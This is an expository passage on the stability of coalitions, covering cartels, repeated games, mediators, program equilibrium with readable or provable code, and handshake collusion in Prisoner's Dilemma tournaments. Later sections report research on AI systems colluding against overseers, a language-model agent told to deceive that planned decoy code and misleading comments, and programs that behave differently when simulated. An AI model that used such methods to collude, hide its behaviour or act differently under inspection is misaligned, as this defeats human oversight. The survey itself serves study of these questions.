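2. C privately offers B 60, and B accepts that too.
3. B says nothing to A. If A knew, it would offer C more than 40, and B might end up with nothing. Because A thinks it has a deal, it stops bidding.
4. B submits a program that names C. B gets 60, C gets 40 and A gets nothing.

B's false promise to A helps B because it keeps A out of the bidding. C can't be sure of B either, since B may have a third offer. If everyone makes false promises, A's program may name B, B's may name C and C's may name A, and then nobody gets anything.

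### Leaving while the others cooperate

In the division game, a player leaves one partner for a better offer from another. A member can also profit by leaving to act alone, as long as the others keep cooperating. Ray illustrates this in his lecture notes with Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

Let three identical firms have no costs, and let the price be 1 minus total output. A firm that produces *q* while the others produce *Q* earns *q*(1 − *Q* − *q*), which is largest when *q* = (1 − *Q*)/2. If there are *m* independent sellers, each therefore produces 1/(*m* + 1) and earns 1/(*m* + 1)². A cartel acts as a single seller and divides its profit equally:

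| Arrangement | Each cartel member earns | Each independent firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| All three collude | 1/12 | – |
| Two collude and one has left | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| All three are independent | – | 1/16 |

A firm that leaves the full cartel earns 1/9 instead of 1/12 if the other two go on colluding. But those two would then earn only 1/18 each, and could get 1/16 each by splitting up. The firm that left would then also earn 1/16, which is less than its original 1/12. Ray concludes that the full cartel is stable if agreements bind their members and every firm looks this far ahead.

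A firm that cheats in secret doesn't face this danger. Each member's share of the cartel's output is 1/6. If two firms produce that amount, the third does best by producing 1/3. It then earns 1/9 and leaves the others 1/18 each, the same as if it had left openly. The loyal firms would prefer to produce more, but they have already submitted their programs. So the full cartel is not even a Nash equilibrium in a single round.

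Two of the three firms cannot sustain an agreement without enforcement either. Suppose all three start as independent sellers producing 1/4 each. If two of them cut their combined output from 1/2 to 3/8, each earns 9/128 instead of 8/128, but either could then earn about 10/128 by expanding again. Delgado and Moreno's *Coalition-Proof Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly* studies firms that submit a schedule of how much they will sell at each price, which is a simple kind of program. A wide range of prices is possible in Nash equilibrium, but with enough firms (at least three when demand is linear), only the Cournot outcome is coalition-proof.

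A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute to it. In Ray's example, a player can gain by leaving the group that provides one, even when binding agreements are possible. Three players who provide the good together get 1 each. If one leaves and the other two continue, the one who left gets 2 and the others get 0.25. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0. The remaining pair would rather continue for 0.25 than stop for 0, so a player can leave and count on getting 2. This differs from the cartel, where each firm stays because it fears that the others would give up if it left.

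Larger coalitions can fail for a similar reason. Ray and Vohra calculated outcomes for Cournot industries of up to nine firms whose agreements bind but whose members may break away. The outcome was always inefficient with five to eight firms, but could be efficient at the other sizes. With five firms, for example, each firm's profit in a full cartel is 1/20. If one firm leaves and the other four form two pairs, it earns 1/16 and each member of a pair earns 1/32. The pairs last because a member who left would set off a complete breakup and earn only 1/36. With three firms, the two left after a departure would not stay together, and that keeps the full cartel together.

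These results go against a view that Ray and Vohra attribute to most economists, that well-informed parties who can sign binding agreements will take every opportunity for joint gain. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) notes that the classic studies of environmental treaties found only small stable coalitions when countries could form just one coalition and leave it freely. In his own model, countries can make unlimited side payments, and ending an agreement also ends any wider agreement built on it, so a member cannot quit while the rest carry on under the same deal. He proves that full cooperation lasts once it is reached, and that three players always reach it.

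### When the same players meet again

Repetition can replace some of the enforcement that a single round lacks. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. If a player values points equally in every round but the game might end, *δ* is the chance of another round. Heitzig notes that impatience, slow negotiations and the risk of a breakdown all lower *δ* and are indistinguishable in a model of this kind.

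Suppose A and B repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Each plans to cooperate until one of them defects and then to defect for ever. If B follows this plan, A has two totals to compare:

- Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*).
- Defecting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. Tossing a fair coin after each round to decide whether to continue would just meet this condition. The threat to defect is credible for a player acting alone because defection is the best reply to defection. But universal defection from the start is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

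The condition stays the same with three players, since each match has the same payoffs. It also applies when two members turn on the third. If A and B keep cooperating with each other but defect against C, each gains 2 points immediately and then loses 2 in every later round once C retaliates. Defecting is worthwhile only if *δ* is below 1/2.

If a member gets *R* per round by cooperating, *T* by cheating and *P* in each round of punishment, it needs a discount factor of at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) to keep cooperating. If the punishment is a return to independent production, this threshold is 4/7 for the three-firm cartel and about 0.75 for a ten-firm cartel. A firm in a larger cartel gives up more immediate profit by holding back its output, so it must put more weight on future profits.

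A known last round undermines cooperation. If the players know there will be ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so everyone defects then. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, a defection in round nine also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on the players knowing when the game will end and expecting one another to reason this way.

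A fixed ending is less of an obstacle to cooperation if the later rounds have more than one equilibrium. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and then the stag hunt twice. They agree to cooperate in the first game and then hunt stag, but to hunt rabbits both times if either defects. A would gain 2 by defecting but then lose 2 in each hunt, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium.

The threat to hunt rabbits may not survive a conversation after the first round, however. Once A has defected, both players would rather forget the threat and hunt stag, which yields 9 instead of 7, so B would have reason to agree if A proposed it. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies a stricter version of the coalition-proof test to cooperation over a limited number of rounds, requiring the plan for the remaining rounds to pass at every stage. The threat fails this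 test because both players would gain by dropping it together.

Permanent punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness. Both players get 1 a round when they could return to 3, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has little to fear. The players can avoid this by choosing a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose the cheat must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim gets 5 in that round, so has no reason to skip it. The cheat gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 a round later, so the threat deters defection if *δ* is at least 2/3. The cheat must also be willing to accept the punishment. Refusing earns 1 immediately but delays the return to cooperation, which loses 3 a round later, so accepting is better if *δ* is at least 1/3.

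Further talk isn't always harmful. In *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2020) found that in coordination games with private preferences, players in an equilibrium that survives renegotiation never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. These games don't rely on a threat of punishment that further talk could undo.

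Suppose now that members detect a defection only with probability *q*, instead of always knowing what the others did. Defecting still gains 2 points at once, but the expected loss is *q* times as large as before. Permanent punishment then deters a defection only if *δ* is at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 2/3 when members detect half of all defections and 10/11 when they detect a tenth.

False alarms can also end cooperation. If each member has a 1% chance per round of appearing to defect when it has cooperated, permanent punishment will end cooperation between two members after about 50 rounds on average. In a coalition of fifty where any apparent defection triggers general punishment, cooperation lasts only two or three rounds on average. Milder punishments limit the damage from mistakes but give less protection against real cheats.

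### Replacing a trusted mediator

A coalition might try to hold together without enforcement by using a mediator. The players privately tell the mediator what they know, and it privately recommends a move to each of them, but it cannot make anyone follow the advice. A mediator could toss the coin for players 1 and 2 in the heads-or-tails game. It could also count the people willing to join a coalition, without naming them, so that an organiser could not inflate the number.

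Computer scientists and game theorists have studied when players can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern extended this work to players who collude. They called an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* players can change its behaviour so that every member gains. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, and an equilibrium that is *k*-resilient for every *k* is Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium.

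*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) illustrates the difference between deviating alone and deviating together with a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, those players get 1 each and everyone else loses 1. When everyone is choosing 0, no player gains by switching to 1 alone, but any two players gain by switching together.

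Abraham and his colleagues built their replacement for the mediator on secret sharing, a way of splitting information so that no small group can read or corrupt it. The simplest case protects against one dishonest player:

1. To share a secret number, a player draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number.
2. It gives each player a different point on the line, away from the axis. One point alone reveals nothing about where the line crosses the axis.
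3. When the players want to recover the secret, they all announce their points. Any two true points determine the line.
4. If there are four players and one announces a false point, the other three points still lie on one line. No other line passes through more than two of the four, so everyone can find the true line and ignore the lie.

With three players, one false point leaves only two true ones. Every pair of points determines a line, so the players can see that somebody has lied but not who. To protect against *k* colluders, the players use a curve that takes *k* + 1 points to determine. The true curve passes through at least *n* − *k* of the *n* announced points, and a false one can pass through at most 2*k*, so the players can always tell them apart if *n* is greater than 3*k*. Players can also do arithmetic on shared numbers without revealing them, so they can carry out a mediator's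 calculations together.

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out what the players need as the number of possible colluders grows. The last column gives the largest number of colluders that a coalition of fifty could withstand in each case:

| Number of players | What talk needs in order to replace the mediator | Colluders among 50 |
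|---|---|---|
| More than 3*k* | Private messages only, for a limited number of rounds | 16 |
| More than 2*k* | Known payoffs and a punishment, with no fixed limit on rounds | 24 |
| More than *k* | Cryptography, and colluders may still gain slightly | 49 |

The punishment in the second row is a set of moves that leaves everyone worse off than the original equilibrium, even if the *k* colluders do their best against it. The threat of punishing everyone is enough to deter a lie even when the players cannot identify the liar. Abraham and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of rounds can work in every such game, because the punishment must at some point stop being effective. These limits mean that talk cannot replace the mediator in at least one game, though it may in others.

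If up to *t* members are malicious or want things that nobody else knows about, and another *k* are ordinary colluders, the first condition becomes *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* confirms that more than 3*k* players are enough even if players can only make threats they would be willing to carry out. If messages can arrive arbitrarily late, the players need *n* > 4*k*, because nobody can distinguish a member who stays silent from one whose message is on its way.

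All these methods reproduce an equilibrium that the players could already have reached with a mediator's help. They cannot make players keep a promise that they gain by breaking. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each player still gains by defecting, whoever advises cooperation. The limits on colluders also hold only if each member is a different person. Online, someone can join a coalition of ten under four names and so act as four colluders, one more than these methods can withstand using private messages alone.

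## What changes when programs can read one another?

If A's and B's programs can read C's before they move, C can still break its promise, but it no longer profits. Suppose the three players from the first section agree to submit Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. Each plays the other two once, for the same payoffs as before:

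| What C submits | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed text | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Constant defection | 4 | 4 | 2 |

When C defects, A and B still recognise each other and get 3 points each from their own match, while every match with C gives each side 1 point. C therefore totals 2 points, and A and B total 4 each. When the programs could not read one another, the same defection gave C 10 points and A and B 3 each.

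C cannot do better with any other program, because A's and B's copies defect against any text but their own. "I will submit the agreed text" is therefore self-committing, even though no enforced contract binds C. If A and B believe C and submit the text, C gets 6 by submitting it too and at most 2 by submitting anything else. C also gains nothing by lying, because if it intends to defect, it gets 2 whether A and B submit the agreed text or programs that always defect.

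A and B need much less trust than the stag hunters did. Suppose A thinks each of the others will submit the text with probability *p* and will otherwise submit constant defection. Submitting the text is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) per match to A, and constant defection is worth 1. The text is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, whereas Calliope had to be more than 7/8 sure of Artemis.

Leaving as a group doesn't help either. If A and B both switch to other programs, each gets at most 1 point from C's copy, and their own match yields at most 6 in total, so together they get at most 8 points instead of 12. All three together already get 18, the most possible. The agreement is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium, which the game without readable code does not have.

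Readable code also spoils the double offer, in which C promised A a pact against B and promised B a pact against A. If each pact has its own text, C can submit only one text. It then gets 3 from the partner whose text it matches and 1 from the other, for a total of 4 instead of 10.

### What talk is still for

Under exact matching, any difference between two programs, even an extra space, prevents cooperation. In a coalition of fifty whose members all play one another once, each gets 147 points if all the texts match. A member with one stray character in its copy gets 49, although it meant to cooperate. If thirty members submit one draft and twenty submit another, they get 107 and 87 points each, even though nobody has lied. Members therefore need to talk to settle on a final text, and they have no reason to mislead one another about which one it is.

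They may disagree about what the text should contain. Suppose that under A and B's text, A's copy defects half the time when it meets B's copy, and B's copy always cooperates. A then gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B would prefer an even deal, but it gets at most 1 by submitting anything else, so both submitting this text is also an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result, a "folk theorem" that conditional code can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. Everyone always defecting also remains an equilibrium, since no program gains by cooperating with opponents that defect whatever they read.

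With so many equilibria, players can miss all of the good ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people whose software assistants must agree on a time to meet:

| What the assistants pick | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
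| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Each person might expect the other to submit a program that picks its submitter's favourite slot but switches if the opposing program never will. The best reply is a program that always picks one's own favourite. If both people reason this way, they submit two programs that never switch, and they don't meet, even though each program could read the other.

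As a remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose wrapping each program in a second one that can renegotiate:

1. The wrapper checks whether the opponent's program has the same kind of wrapper.
2. If it does, the wrapper works out what the two inner programs would do against each other.
3. Each wrapper contains a list of replacements for bad outcomes. If both lists give the same replacement for this outcome, both programs play it.
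4. Otherwise, the wrapper leaves the decision to the inner program.

Both wrappers could replace any clash with slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, players have nothing to lose by accepting replacements until each gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Here that payoff is 1, the same minimum that Rabin found for players who talk for long enough. One assumption is that nobody will punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. The players also need to know what a wrapper looks like, which they can also settle by talking.

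### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Exact matching rejects programs that would have cooperated but have a different text. A program can avoid this by trying to prove what its opponent will do. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues took this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell studied a version they named DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof up to some length *k* and cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs are written in a formal system of arithmetic, in which numbers stand for programs.

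Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other as long as *k* is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about the first. That circularity could seem likely to make both proof searches fail, in which case both copies would defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of P exists, DupocBot's search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

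The theorem sounds like a trick, but its proof is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
3. The system can reproduce the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
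4. It can also prove "if P is provable, then P". Joining the two statements gives "if L is provable, then P", which is L.
5. L therefore has a proof and, by step 2, so does P.

DupocBot also needs the proof of P to fit within its limit. In 2019, Critch proved a version of the theorem that guarantees this for large *k*, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result by computer.

DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because the formal system proves only true statements. Its opponent can therefore get 3 by cooperating and at most 1 by defecting, so two copies form a program equilibrium. Unlike a program that requires an exact match, DupocBot can also cooperate with different programs, such as CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

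A small change to the code can reverse the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more trusting. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so Löb's theorem applies to defection rather than cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, and the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects.

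Proof search is computationally impractical, according to Duclaux and colleagues, who worked out the results of matches by mathematical argument instead of running the programs. Some honest programs are also hard to verify. Lin and colleagues note that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will cooperate, and DupocBot defects whenever its search fails. A coalition that relied on DupocBot would have to keep its members' code simple enough for the search to prove that they will cooperate.

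### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against his, and copies that move.

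Suppose two copies of a program meet, and each cooperates outright with probability *ε* = 1/20 and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. The simulated copy follows the same rule, so the simulations form a chain of 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates outright and every earlier one copies that move, so both copies are certain to cooperate.

A program that always defects gets 5 when this program cooperates outright, which happens with probability *ε*, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 4*ε*, or 1.2 when *ε* is 1/20, compared with 3 for cooperating. A rival that defects only occasionally, raising its chance of defecting by a small amount *d*, gains 2*d* in the match itself. But with probability 1 − *ε* the simulation detects the change and Oesterheld's program defects more often in return, so the rival loses about 3(1 − *ε*)*d*. Occasional defection therefore brings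 no net gain as long as *ε* is at most 1/3.

This works in the three-player example because the players meet in pairs. If all three played a single game, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If *ε* were below 1/2, the simulations could multiply forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which lets them all stop at the same depth.

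Simulation tests behaviour directly, so it doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written. But the test is reliable only if the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real match. A program that could detect simulation, perhaps by checking how long it had been running, could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match.

### What inspection misses

A coalition may want to fix how members treat one another while letting each author decide how to play against outsiders. The members' programs then share the same text except for a section of each author's own code, the payload, which the programs have to skip when they compare texts. If the payload can affect moves against fellow members, a member can hide a betrayal in it and still pass the comparison.

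Identical texts can also behave differently, because a program may read the round number, the clock or a file on its author's computer. If the agreed text reads its instructions from such a file, C can submit the exact text and change the file. A rule in the shared text, such as defecting in the last round, is visible to everyone, but somebody has to notice it before the coalition adopts the text.

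The code that reads other programs may be faulty too. Suppose A's program cooperates if the agreed text appears anywhere in the opponent's file. C can paste that text into a comment, which the computer ignores, and then add code that always defects. In a tournament where people submitted programs, a member of the CloneBot coalition betrayed it even though the programs could read one another.

Experts can misjudge what a program will do even when its full text is short and available to them. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They gave an example in which it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against everyone. If DIMCID found a proof of the quoted statement, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would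 be false and the whole statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists whatever the opponent does.

Finally, inspection can't make members submit the agreed text. The other programs treat those who don't as outsiders, so they can't take much, but the coalition is smaller than the others expected. If A turned down another coalition because C promised to join this one, A has still lost something by believing C.

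### Programs that see only part of one another

A payload is an example of a program that others can only partly read. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a set of probabilities in place of its opponent's code. A program might receive, for example, a probability of 0.7 that its opponent is DupocBot and 0.3 that it is a constant defector. The opponent's actual program determines these probabilities, but other programs might produce the same ones. With full transparency, one program has a probability of 1, while with no transparency the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits.

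Reading part of a program doesn't help if the part that determines its move stays hidden. Suppose that C can replace any program with one that looks the same to A but makes whatever move C wants, and that A can do the same to C. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the players don't choose their programs at random, the equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the original game, without readable code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. A coalition has this problem if its payload can override the shared code, however much of the text its members can compare. A player who can only test an opponent on known inputs has it too, because the opponent can cooperate on those and defect on others.

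Duclaux and colleagues also studied how much transparency cooperation needs, using eight programs that included DupocBot, CupodBot, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and programs that simulate their opponents. Their payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. With full transparency, they found three kinds of equilibrium, in which both players always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate 11/18 of the time. Every fully cooperative equilibrium required each player to submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

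To see which equilibrium would emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures of programs and reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program that copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. When the researchers added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one target, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

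They then reduced the transparency. Each program cooperated only if its information gave a high enough probability to opponents it would want to cooperate with. They called this minimum probability its caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, and based the information on similarities either in how programs behave or in their source code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

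| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Populations switched abruptly from defection to cooperation as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

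Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that collude against the people overseeing them, so they use the transparency threshold to judge how much information to withhold. A coalition would want transparency above that threshold. But the exact figures depend on the eight programs chosen and on the unsolved logic problem of how long a proof must be to show that another search has failed. The researchers assumed that such proofs would not fit within a program's limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

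Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The simulated populations escaped it through long trial and error. Players who submit one program each can't do that, so they would have to find the better equilibrium by talking.

### Language models as readers and authors

The programs a coalition receives might be harder to analyse than those experts write for a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could predict how ordinary strategy code would behave. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a program and predicts whether that program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

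OpenAI's o4-mini had the best result, scoring 88% on code with the comments removed and the strategies' names replaced. It still scored 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code, so it wasn't relying mainly on labels. Models did much better when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, a smaller model, rose from 40% to 80% on the original code. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

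These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. At 88% accuracy, a model would still misjudge about six of the other 49 programs in a coalition of fifty. The test programs also weren't written to fool anyone, and a model might find a traitor's code harder to judge.

In the same study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played a ten-move match in each of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other's current code during the match. The researchers told some agents to deceive, others only to maximise their score, and others to maximise it cooperatively and without deception.

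All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The others exploited these cooperative agents only moderately, because they often wrote code to defend themselves. Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. Reading code may therefore matter most when players submit only once and have no past moves to respond to.

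The researchers also used the average scores to simulate populations of the three kinds of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of only cooperative agents and populations of only agents told to deceive were both stable. In the second game, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In this game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over from any starting mixture.

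One agent's plan for the Coin Game shows what a deceptive program might look like. Its opponent followed a predictable rule, so the agent planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose its own accordingly. It planned to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy strategy, give the real functions bland names, and describe the program in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program kept the simulation and a bland name but left out the decoy and the misleading comment. The instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments, which may explain the missing comment. A careful reader could have worked out from the code what the program did.

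Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models could cooperate without first agreeing on a text. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases.

This is much more forgiving than an exact match, but both agents had instructions to look for similarity, and neither was trying to imitate a friend. The researchers had suggested methods such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. A traitor could pass that check by using those words about as often as a friend would.

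Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write programs in turn, each in response to the other player's latest code. In three simple games where both players always received the same payoff, the programs quickly settled on the best outcome. Results were less stable in a food-gathering game on a grid, which required more complicated coordination. Writing in turn can take the place of talk, because the second author can read the exact program it is responding to. When everyone submits at once, authors can rely only on one another's promises. Players in the three simple games had no reason to break a promise, since their payoffs were always the same.

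## How did coalitions fare in tournaments where programs could not read one another?

Programs that cannot read one another's code can still recognise fellow members by how they play. If a match lasts many moves, they can use the first few as a handshake, an opening sequence their programmers agreed on beforehand. Researchers have tested this mainly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before and about 200 moves per match. Every program plays every other, and the one with the highest total payoff wins.

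### The handshake and its cost

Suppose A and B agree to open with defect, cooperate, defect. Each of their programs then does the following:

1. It plays those three moves, whatever its opponent does.
2. It compares the opponent's first three moves with the agreed ones.
3. If they match, it cooperates for the rest of the match.
4. If they differ, it defects for the rest of the match.

When A's program meets B's, both defect on the first and third moves and get 1 point each time instead of 3. Each finishes a 200-move match with 596 points instead of 600, so the handshake lowers members' scores very little.

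Opening with a defection can lose a program far more points against outsiders. A well-known program called Grim answers any defection by defecting in every later round, so a program that opens with a defection can get at most 204 points against it, instead of 600. A and B lose nothing if they would defect against every outsider anyway, but the loss matters for a program designed to cooperate with some of them.

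Shorter handshakes take fewer moves but are easier to match by accident. An opponent that moves at random will play a given three-move sequence one time in eight, and a given seven-move sequence one time in 128. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, measured the trade-off by entering teams of two to five programs against 18 standard ones. Handshakes of about seven moves worked best. With shorter ones, programs mistook too many outsiders for teammates, and longer ones left fewer moves to play after learning whether the opponent was a teammate.

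### Copying a handshake

Anyone who knows the sequence can play it. If C's program plays the three moves that A and B agreed on and then always defects, A's and B's programs will go on cooperating. C gets 990 points against each of them, and they each get 5. C might have learned the sequence from a careless member, or by joining the talks and pretending to agree.

A and B can limit the damage by watching the opponent's moves throughout the match. C would then get 5 points for its first defection after the handshake and 1 for each later move, for a total of 206. It would get 596 if it kept cooperating like a real member.

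Programs that keep checking also did better in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017), which compared 164 programs in simulated populations where copies of successful programs gradually replaced the others. Two of these programs, Collective Strategy and Handshake, open with a signal and cooperate with any opponent that returns it, but only Collective Strategy stops if the opponent later defects. In contests that began with one copy each of two programs, Collective Strategy took over the population in 66.5% of runs on average, the best result of any program, and Handshake did so in 62.4%. The researchers also bred three new programs by repeatedly altering them and keeping the most successful versions, and two of these developed handshakes that nobody had written in.

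### The Southampton team

The best-known use of handshakes came in 2004, when Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, reran two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had organised some twenty years earlier. Tit for tat, a program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, had won both of Axelrod's tournaments. Kendall let each entrant submit several programs, and he received 223 programs in total.

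*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs to a tournament. The programs recognised one another by a sequence of five to ten opening moves. Some then acted as helpers, cooperating on every move while a leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a move and the helper got none. Helpers always defected against outsiders to hold down the scores of the leader's rivals.

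Southampton took the top three places, while many of its helpers finished at the bottom. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give the leading scores in the league without noise. They had entered several programs themselves:

| Place | Program | Entrant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
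| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim | Standard entry | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT | Slany and Kienreich | 96,291 |

Slany and Kienreich think Grim probably placed high because of Southampton's helpers. Grim stopped cooperating after a single defection, so it wasted almost no moves on opponents that would never cooperate.

The size of the Southampton team is uncertain. Rogers and colleagues, who were its members, later wrote that they had entered four groups of 28, or 112 programs, which would be just over half the field. Slany and Kienreich give the same total. The program files could confirm the number, but *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) lists them as unavailable. The team told Grossman that it would have won with about 20 programs, far fewer than it had used.

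### Recognition despite noise

The anniversary contest also had a noisy league, in which a program that chose to cooperate might defect by accident, or the reverse. If each move goes wrong with probability 1/10, two programs both complete a handshake of *L* moves without error with probability 0.9^(2*L*), which is 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. In experiments with this much noise, Rogers and colleagues found that the best length for a plain handshake fell from about seven moves to three.

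Their solution came from coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, as the University of Southampton (2004) explained when it announced the win. An error-correcting code uses more moves than the message strictly needs, so that the receiver can repair mistakes. The team's 2004 entry used a Hamming code, which works like this:

1. There are 128 possible sequences of seven moves. The code uses only 16 of them, and any two of those differ in at least three places.
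2. The team picks one of the 16 as its handshake.
3. If noise changes one move, the result differs from the handshake in one place and from every other valid sequence in at least two.
4. The receiving program looks for the nearest valid sequence and so recovers the handshake.

A longer code, known as BCH, uses 15 moves and can repair three mistakes. The team compared these codes with a plain handshake, for a leader and four helpers playing against 18 other programs:

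| Handshake | Moves | Chance that two members recognise each other | Chance of rejecting a random outsider | Leader's score divided by tit for tat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 53% | 75% | 1.14 |
| Hamming | 7 | 72% | 88% | 1.18 |
| BCH | 15 | 89% | 94% | 1.22 |

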